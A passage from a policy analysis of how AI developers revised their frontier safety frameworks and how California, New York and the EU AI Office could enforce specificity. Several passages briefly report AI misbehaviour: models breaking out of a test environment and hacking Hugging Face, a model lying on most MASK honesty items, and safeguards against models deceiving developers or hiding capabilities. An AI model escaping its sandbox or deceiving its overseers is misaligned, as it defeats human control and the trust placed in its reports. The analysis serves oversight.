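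In the six revisions before January 1, 2026, companies weakened, removed or moved 113 of the 144 commitments they materially changed, or 78 percent. In the six revisions after that date, they did so to 117 of 162, or 72 percent. With so few revisions, the six-point drop is weak evidence of a real change.

Zhu's counts are more favorable to the law if Anthropic is excluded. The largest of the later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the company's legal framework. Without Anthropic in either period, the share of changed commitments that were weakened, removed or moved falls from 76 percent in the earlier period to 60 percent in the later one. But most of this improvement comes from Google and Meta, for which the share was only 17 of 40 in 2026. For Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver together, it was 71 percent.

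Companies also added 121 commitments in the later period, compared with 52 in the earlier one. Meta's new framework accounts for 57 of the 121. An addition can be anything from a firm promise to a statement of what a company "may" do, so these figures are better evidence of wider coverage than of greater specificity.

Language models did much of the coding, using rules that Zhu wrote, and no second person coded the changes independently. Individual changes are firmer evidence than the totals because readers can check each change against the published texts.

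Microsoft's 2025 framework promised a discussion of possible improvements every six months, while its February 2026 version promises one at least every twelve. In the change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the Code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have reduced its promise to the legal minimum.

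xAI used to have a numerical condition for deploying a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below one in two on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 xAI replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security. The new wording closely follows the Code's concepts, but it is much harder to check. The old condition was not strict, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but anyone with the test results could have applied it.

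Meta's revised framework is more detailed but less strict. The old framework prohibited the external release of a "high" risk model. The new one allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. Meta openly acknowledges this change in its change log, which is unusual.

Companies' accounts of their revisions often don't make clear what changed. When companies published an account, they failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in revisions from 2026. California's requirement to publish a justification for material changes has therefore not made those changes noticeably easier to find. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the promises it altered.

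### OpenAI before and after

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and its Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026. The second did not replace the first, so a subject missing from the Frontier Governance Framework may still appear in the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category without tiers | Added, with little detail |
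| Loss of control | Separate categories, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards | One category with three tiers | Reorganized, with tiers added |
| Safeguards | Linked to capability levels | "Appropriate", with none listed for any tier | Lost detail |
| Deployment decisions | The board may reverse them | Refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail | Stayed in the voluntary document |

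The wording of some additions shows their source. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes any autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists the same four crimes. The manipulation category, which California's definition does not require, most likely comes from the Code.

The additions to the new document that are easiest to check are procedural. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every twelve months and publish material changes, with justifications, within 30 days. It will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. The document also names the subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and Europe. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this, although it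 promises this only for the Code. An outsider with the records could check all of these additions, but they mostly repeat what the law already requires, and none of them specifies what test result would stop a release.

The law did not cause every weak passage. OpenAI says it "may solicit" outside advice, but it had already weakened a similar commitment before any of these laws applied. Its 2023 framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. According to Zhu, the April 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentioned the change.

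### Anthropic before and after

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more risks than its Responsible Scaling Policy did in 2025, but it seems to contain less detail. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and objects that its risk tiers have no binding mitigations. SaferAI chose to grade the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the compliance framework because it considered the policy "more comprehensive".

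A commitment can lose detail when it moves to another document, as Anthropic's commitment on security audits did. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would develop plans for audits, which it expected to include sampling-based checks of whether security controls worked and periodic simulated attacks by recognized experts. Anthropic dropped this passage from version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Its compliance framework says more generally that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

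The new version no longer describes the tests or the testers. However, Anthropic promised only to develop plans in the old passage, while the new one describes a current practice in a document that California requires Anthropic to follow. An investigator could catch Anthropic if it stopped independent reviews altogether, but would have trouble proving that a cursory review broke the commitment.

The compliance framework also commits Anthropic to a change log with justifications within 30 days of a material update. The log shows that Anthropic often changes its voluntary policy first and then updates the legal document. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sixteen days later it revised the compliance framework's threshold for automated research to match. A June update had also aligned some of the framework's terminology with earlier versions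 of the policy. Both more precise and weaker thresholds can therefore pass from the voluntary policy into the legally binding text.

Having two documents does not by itself make the public worse off. In 2025 Anthropic had a detailed policy that no framework law required it to follow. By January 2026 it still had that policy, along with a less detailed document that California could enforce. But a company may feel freer to weaken its voluntary document once another one satisfies the law.

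Anthropic weakened its policy two months after publishing the compliance framework. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, a commitment to delete model weights, and a rule that required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Of the 60 commitments that Anthropic materially changed, it weakened, removed or moved 56.

### Why it is hard to attribute these changes to the law

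Anthropic attributed its revision to competition, which is a plausible explanation. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the old rules, finding that a model had those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals continued.

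Fear of penalties under the adherence duty explains this revision less well, because Anthropic had already named a different document as its legal framework and so had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary policy. The law might still have mattered indirectly, because Anthropic could fall back on a document that satisfied it. The published record does not show whether Anthropic would have made the revision anyway.

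The dates do not show which of the possible causes explains the changes either. The Code came out in July 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 that September, so companies could prepare for both before January 2026. xAI published a revised framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the California act took effect, and Zhu counts it among the earlier revisions. If it were moved to the later group, the weakening share would fall by about nine points instead of six. Google released version 3.0 of its framework a week before the governor signed the bill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that this version replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Google may have made that change because of the coming laws or because it was reorganizing its committees.

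There is no good comparison group for judging the Code's effect. Meta did not sign the Code, and its framework has no manipulation threshold. But California's law applies to Meta, and one company is too little evidence of what the signatories would have written without the Code, especially since Meta rewrote its framework in the same period.

Naver is probably less exposed to both laws. Under its 2024 framework, it was to evaluate systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this rule with separate criteria for context, use and impact. If neither law influenced Naver, companies can evidently drop numerical triggers without legal pressure. But only a summary page of the 2024 framework is still public, so a full comparison would be unreliable.

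Five of the twelve companies, including Amazon and NVIDIA, had published only one version of their framework by Zhu's September 2026 study. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025 and scored 18 percent in SaferAI's grading, which was the median. If California's act covers Amazon and the company relies on this document, it evidently believes that a typical framework from before the law is specific enough. That would be direct evidence that the law requires little specificity, but without a ruling from a court or regulator, it shows only what Amazon thinks the law requires.

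The AI Office could study the Code's effect on signatories better than outside researchers can, because it receives their full frameworks and every update. It could compare successive versions that the public may never see, and check whether the unpublished texts contain the measurable tiers and specific safeguards that the public summaries lack.

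## How a US state could find a framework too vague

In California, a company publishes its framework on its website without prior state approval, and the state can object only afterwards, in court. The penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows only the Attorney General to bring these cases. It sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog group that finds a framework too vague can complain to the Attorney General, but it can't sue under the clause.

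### How a case would proceed in California

An investigation could start with a complaint, a news story or a tip from an employee. Employees are the best source on vagueness because they know which details the company left out. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing on the final bill, quotes supporters who wrote that the bill protects employees who report violations of the act. The Attorney General can then demand internal documents with an investigative subpoena and, if the documents support a case, sue on one or more of four grounds.

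| Ground | What the state has to prove | Effect of vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| No "compliant document" | The framework does not meet the content requirement | Vagueness is the alleged violation |
| Breach of the company's own framework | The company did not do what it wrote | Helps the company |
| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and the good-faith exception does not apply | Usually helps the company |
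| Unreported critical safety incident | An incident met the legal definition, and the company did not report it in time | None |

Legislators weakened two of these provisions before passing the bill. They added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The clause does not define what counts as a single violation. A company with a thin framework could owe at most $1 million if the whole framework counts as one violation, or $10 million if each of the ten subjects counts separately. Every company the framework duty covers takes in more than $500 million a year, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. It is also half of what the state's Department of Justice expected to spend each year on enforcing the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The department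 planned to hire eight people and said it could not absorb the cost without new funding.

A company might worry more about being ordered to rewrite its framework than about the fine. The penalty clause does not provide for such an order, but California's general law against unlawful business practices allows the Attorney General to seek injunctions, and a prosecutor might add a claim under that law.

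### The case against a framework that only fills the headings

Suppose a company publishes ten short paragraphs, one for each subject on California's list. Under the heading on third parties, it writes, "We engage outside experts where this would be useful." The other nine are much the same.

The prosecutor would begin with the word "compliant". The act penalizes failure to publish a compliant document, so posting any document under the right title is not enough, and a court has to compare the text with the act's list of required subjects. The list requires the company to describe *how* it approaches each subject, and the act defines a framework as a set of "protocols".

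Next, the prosecutor would have to show that the paragraphs describe nothing. One way is to ask whether two companies with opposite practices could both truthfully publish the same sentence. The sentence about outside experts would be true of a company that gave six evaluators desks and internal access for four months, and also of one that phoned a professor once. It therefore does not describe how either company uses third parties. An expert witness could cite *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify.

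The best evidence that a framework is too vague would probably come from the company's own files. If a subpoena produced a 40-page testing manual with pass marks for every dangerous capability, the company could hardly argue that it had nothing more to describe. It would also have trouble justifying the omission as protecting secrets, because the act's redaction rule already covers those. The company could correctly reply that every description is shorter than what it describes, but a summary that omits every result that would change the company's behavior is a poor description of how it uses thresholds.

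Parts of OpenAI's framework show where a prosecutor might look in a real document:

- **Internal use.** California's tenth subject is catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models. OpenAI has no section on this. It writes that its processes cover models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. It does not specify the cases.
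- **Standards.** OpenAI's approach is "informed by" two named standards, ISO 42001 and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. It does not name any practice that it took from either.
- **Incidents.** OpenAI outlines its response but leaves the procedures to a separate incident response plan. A prosecutor could subpoena the plan and compare the two.

The rest of the 20-page document is more detailed, so a court would be unlikely to find that OpenAI had published no framework at all. A prosecutor would therefore do better to challenge one heading than the whole text.

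The legislative record offers some support. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators that "capability thresholds must be disclosed in protocols and reports" and that developers must document mitigation steps when a model exceeds a threshold. "Disclosed" is more demanding than "approaches". But a judge might give this passage little weight because it appears in a paragraph about whistleblowers and does not match the enacted wording.

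The prosecutor could not win by showing that a company's safety practices are weak because, as ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out, no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. A company that described a weak test in exact detail would have a good defense against a "compliant document" claim, while a company with excellent tests and an empty paragraph about them would not.

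### The company's defense

The company would reply that it described its approach, which is all the verb requires, and that legislators had dropped the specificity clause of the vetoed SB 1047. It could also quote a letter from the bill's supporters, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced. They wrote that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using" and prescribes no technical standards, and they called its demands minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. Since the voluntary frameworks of 2025 were mostly vague, the company could argue that legislators knew what they were accepting.

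That letter is weaker evidence than it looks. It describes developers reporting incidents to the Attorney General, but the final bill has them report to the Office of Emergency Services, so the letter is apparently about an earlier version. It also argues against technical standards, such as a required test score. A prosecutor who wants a company to publish its own threshold is asking for transparency about the company's approach, which the supporters said the bill would bring.

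Fair notice is a more serious defense. Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a law that imposes penalties must give people a reasonable chance to know what it forbids. The company could argue that it had no way to know before publishing how much detail would be enough, because California has no rule, court decision or official example that settles the question. Courts tend to apply the doctrine less strictly to civil penalties on businesses than to crimes, and a law can be unclear in borderline cases but still plainly rule out an empty paragraph. But the defense gets stronger as a framework comes closer to an ordinary description of a process.

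The Attorney General could weaken the defense by writing to the company first, listing the headings he considers inadequate and giving it 60 days to fix them. A company that ignored the letter could no longer claim it had no warning. His office already uses such letters in other AI matters. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that the office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualized images that the company's chatbot had produced.

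The company could also point out that its rivals write the same way, and a judge might hesitate to penalize one developer for language that half the industry uses. There is also a policy argument for the company's position. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A court that read a high standard of detail into the act would move California closer to prescriptive rules.

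The state would have a good chance of winning a challenge to a heading followed by nothing, or only by a sentence that any company could publish. It would probably lose a challenge to a paragraph that names a committee, a test and a stage of development but leaves the decision to judgment. Most published frameworks consist largely of paragraphs like that.

### What California has done so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have sued a company over the level of detail in its framework or published guidance on how much detail is required. It also has no obvious body to write binding guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that California's act, unlike New York's, gives no broad rulemaking power to the agency that oversees it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates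 to some of the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, but its recommendations are not binding.

The fullest outside advice on implementing the act is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. Its summary sets no minimum level of detail but warns that early choices on such questions "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the report's ideas may reach the state quickly. In court, though, a company could use the report to argue that if thirteen specialists still described the level of detail as an open design choice in November 2026, a developer could hardly have known in January what level was required.

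The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has taken other action on AI. In February he told Reuters he was building an AI accountability program. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta*. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes both a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and continued monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

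In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the allegations as deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. Both summaries concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public, and neither includes an allegation that it published too little detail.

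The state may have had little choice, because SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reported that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, considered the narrower law a mistake. If the lawsuit reveals OpenAI's internal testing documents, however, a prosecutor could later compare them with the published framework.

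### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. The department has regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may seek a similar leading role in AI.

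Neither law firm lists any power for the office to approve a framework or send one back. The office will collect two kinds of "assessments", but neither is a grade for a framework. Large developers must pay assessments, which are shares of the office's running costs. They must also send it summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can impose penalties itself only over disclosure statements and fees, such as up to $1,000 a day for filing a disclosure statement late.

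The office can influence vagueness mainly through its power to adopt regulations "as needed". It could define "in detail" by requiring, for instance, that a framework name the test behind each threshold and the result that would meet it. Developers would then know the standard in advance, which would leave them little room to argue that they lacked fair notice. A developer might still challenge the rule in court on the ground that it goes beyond the statute.

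No draft of such a rule seems to exist yet. The office must give notice and take public comments before it adopts a rule, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies will almost certainly publish their first New York frameworks without a definition. Federal opposition could slow the process. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California acts are likely targets.

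Davis Polk notes that New York's act forbids false statements about catastrophic risk in general but provides no enforcement against them. A developer can face penalties for misleading statements about its legal framework, but if it also has a voluntary policy, an exaggerated claim there would be harder to punish under New York's act than under California's.

Nothing will happen on this subject in Illinois before 2028, when the framework and audit duties begin. If an auditor then reported that a developer had not "substantially complied" because two headings were empty, the report would save state lawyers much of the work of proving it. The auditor would be a professional, hired by the developer, who had read the internal documents. But the auditor's finding would not settle the legal question of how much detail "describes how" requires.

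### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous safeguard

The two best-known allegations under California's act concern the adherence duty. Both come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments and supported SB 53.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring a model with a High cyber rating to have special safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

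OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI read it as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI cited proxy tests and its own experts' judgment as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

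Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy, and its previous model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Midas Project added that if OpenAI had really found the wording unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

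No court appears to have answered the legal question this dispute raises, which is whether ambiguity in a safety framework should count against the company or in its favor. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party who drafted it, but they often read an ambiguous law that imposes penalties in the defendant's favor. A safety framework resembles both, because the company drafts the text and the state penalizes breaches of it. If courts applied the contract rule, a company would gain nothing by writing an unclear sentence, but if they applied the rule for penal laws, the company could use that sentence as a defense.

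The timing of the explanation also matters, because companies must publish material changes to their frameworks. OpenAI had nothing to publish if the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the report narrowed the safeguard, OpenAI had changed a commitment in a document about a single model. Calvin essentially complained that OpenAI had neither followed the framework nor updated it.

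The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The same allegation would be harder to bring today. In February OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the law presumably bound it to follow the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework under the act. A prosecutor could still cite OpenAI's statement in the new document that the two "together describe" its practices, but that would be a less direct way to show a breach.

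### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The second allegation concerns the newer framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the act at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any of the framework's four categories.

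OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It called that framework "the foundation of our approach" and described the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, although OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

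The strength of the allegation depends on which sentence of the framework a prosecutor cites. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is not a plain promise to publish a tier for every model. It could argue that using tiers was not practicable for loss of control, where it calls most of its tiers exploratory. The qualifier, which was in the text from the start, gives OpenAI a defense against the most natural version of the complaint.

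Two other sentences have no such qualifier. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments at each launch, either in a system card or elsewhere. California also requires the public transparency report to summarize such assessments and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published something about the result of its loss-of-control assessment for Astra, unless it did no such assessment, which would contradict its statement that it estimates this risk.

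OpenAI might answer that its system cards include relevant tests under other names, since the Preparedness Framework covers related subjects such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. That could be enough, because "details" is a vague word. It would also be more specific than the answer OpenAI gave, which does not explain what happened to the assessment of loss of control. The complaint about cyber offense is weaker in substance, since a public rating of "Critical" gives readers at least as much information as a tier number would. The complaint about manipulation is weaker still, because OpenAI writes that it is only beginning to develop an assessment, and California does not require one.

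### The legal risk of precise wording

In both disputes, the Midas Project had a case only because it could compare OpenAI's conduct with definite statements OpenAI had written about the safeguards attached to a High rating and about publishing assessments. OpenAI's best defenses came from wording that was unclear or qualified.

xAI's old 50 percent limit on dishonesty shows how much a number can expose a company. One week after xAI published the limit in August 2025, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on the same test. California's act was not yet in effect, but if it had been, a prosecutor would have needed little more than the framework, the score and the release date. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That is an argument about scope, the one part of the commitment that the number did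 not fix.

The same exercise is much harder when a commitment depends on adjectives, as a Google release in February 2026 shows. Google's framework committed it to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The release, an updated version of its Deep Think mode, scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later added that it had carried out more safety evaluations. A rise of more than 50 points looks material, but a prosecutor would have to prove that this benchmark is the right measure, that the underlying model had changed, and that the additional evaluations were not enough.

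Companies that write precise frameworks risk breach claims. A vague framework is open to a "compliant document" claim, but nobody seems to have brought one. A company defending against such a claim could even quote Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who told Nolan that the act amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". One successful suit over an empty heading might do more to make frameworks specific than a larger maximum fine, which would apply to both kinds of claim and so also make precise promises riskier.

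## How the EU AI Office judges signatories' frameworks

The Code requires each signatory to send the full text of its framework to the AI Office, so the office doesn't have to open an investigation to get it. Its staff can also ask the signatory what a vague passage means. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can also demand answers, test models and impose fines. As of December 6, however, it does not appear to have published a judgment on any signatory's framework.

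### What the AI Office receives

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the AI Act's computing threshold. If the company has signed the Code, it must also "confirm" its framework, meaning settle on a final version. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, it must do this within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

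These deadlines can leave officials little time. For example, a company that releases a model three weeks after notifying the Commission must confirm the framework by the end of the first week and may take another week to send it. The AI Office could then have the text for only seven days before the launch. But the large developers already have frameworks, so for most new models officials will only have to read an update. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the text.

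The Code has no approval step. A signatory may release its model whether or not anyone at the AI Office has read the framework.

Officials can also compare the framework with the model report, in which the company must justify in detail why it accepts a model's risks. If a framework promises only "enhanced measures" for tier 2 models, the report on a tier 2 model should show what those measures were. If two such models got very different safeguards without a good reason, officials would have evidence that the framework does not determine what the company does.

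### How a signatory assesses itself

A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss at another company, if it involved a similar model and suggests that the signatory's risks are unacceptable. Other signatories with similar models may therefore have had to reassess their frameworks too when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

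The assessment covers the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. To assess adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, including models it expects to develop or release over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each time it failed to follow the framework and explains why. If it sees a risk of further failures, it must write a plan to prevent them.

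A vague framework makes the adherence part of the assessment easy to pass, because it contains few commitments the company could break. The adequacy part is harder to pass this way because it concerns the processes themselves, so a company with weak tests should fail it however the framework is worded. But the company carries out the assessment itself. The Code's measure on notifications covers frameworks and their updates but does not mention the assessments, so the AI Office may have to ask for them. A signatory that released a covered model in autumn 2025 should by now have at least one assessment to hand over.

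### From a conversation to a fine

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. In these meetings, officials ask companies to clarify and improve how they manage systemic risk. The AI Office held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began and expected to hold more afterward. It may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

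*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists those powers by article of the AI Act. The last column below suggests how officials might use each power against a vague framework.

| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask which test result would put a model in tier 2 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Check whether it has already reached tier 2 |
| 93 | Request measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Obtain safeguards that the framework left unspecified |
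| 101 | Impose fines | Penalize a breach of the Act or a misleading answer |

Article 91 is the most useful of these against vagueness. If a framework defines a tier by "substantial uplift", an official can use it to ask what the company counts as substantial, who decides, and what the last three models scored. The company may not reply with just another vague term, because the Commission can fine it for incomplete or misleading information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

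However, answering a request does not commit the company to any future conduct, and the company does not have to copy its answer into the framework. One way to secure a commitment is through a formal dialogue under Article 93 of the Act. If the company offers during that dialogue to adopt certain mitigations, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

The Commission has limited power to order a company to rewrite a vague paragraph. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. For those risks, the Commission can request mitigations once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So officials who find a paragraph on biological safeguards too vague probably have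 to persuade the company to change it, find a serious problem with a model, or argue that the company has already broken Article 55 and should pay a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An implementing regulation on the procedure took effect on August 10. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how the Commission appoints independent experts and gets access to a model, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

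The AI omnibus, a package of amendments, does not seem to have changed these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The maximum fine is unchanged from the 2024 text.

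### When a framework falls short of the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory that breaks it does not automatically break the law, which is Article 55. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes the article's four duties, which do not include writing a framework: evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model.

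A signatory with an inadequate framework loses the easiest way to prove that it complies with Article 55, at least on the point where the framework falls short. It must then prove compliance by other adequate means.

OpenAI's section on harmful manipulation, which has no risk tiers in the public version, shows how such a dispute might go. If the AI Office's version has none either, officials could tell OpenAI that it cannot rely on the Code for this risk. OpenAI could answer that its monitoring after release meets Article 55 better than a laboratory test would. The Commission would then have to judge the monitoring by how many campaigns OpenAI catches, how quickly it catches them, and what it does about them. It might conclude that OpenAI meets Article 55 without risk tiers.

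The detailed requirements are in the voluntary Code, and the binding Act is much more general, which is awkward for anyone who wants specific frameworks. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) argues that the Code still shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, so a company that proposes a substitute for risk tiers should expect officials to ask whether the substitute works as well. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

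CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Officials will probably act this way, but the Act's wording is weaker. Article 55 reserves the presumption for companies that follow harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write. Until such a standard exists, companies may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission therefore probably has more freedom to question a signatory's evidence than the word "presumption" suggests.

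In August 2025, the Commission found the Code "adequate", meaning that a company can show compliance with the Act by following it. The finding does not establish whether Google or Mistral has followed the Code. In a signatory's yearly assessment, "adequacy" refers to the company's opinion of its own processes. A company that advertised its framework as adequate on either basis would be claiming an endorsement that the AI Office has not publicly given to anyone.

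### The first year, and companies that did not sign

When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, it promised a year of leniency. If a signatory did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume it was acting in good faith and help it comply rather than accuse it of violating the Act. A signatory that wrote a framework with little detail in autumn 2025 therefore ran little risk of being accused of a violation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative".

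That promise expired on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have a separate grace period until August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Most of the large developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that requires a framework, and Meta did not sign any of it.

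Meta, which has not signed the Code, must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. But it has no duty under the Code to send its framework within five days, define measurable tiers or forecast when it will reach the next tier. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and model access, because officials know less about how they comply. It suggested that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences.

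Such a comparison would be uncomfortable for Meta because its framework has no threshold for manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks of large-scale harm that the most advanced providers have to address. Meta could argue that its models pose little risk of this kind, or that it manages the risk elsewhere, but it could not simply reply that it never agreed to write a tier for manipulation.

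Whether a company benefits from not signing the Code depends on how many questions the AI Office actually asks. Signatories take on more exact duties and get more trust. Meta, which did not sign, has vaguer duties but must defend its own approach, so it will be better off than the signatories if the AI Office is too busy to press it.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

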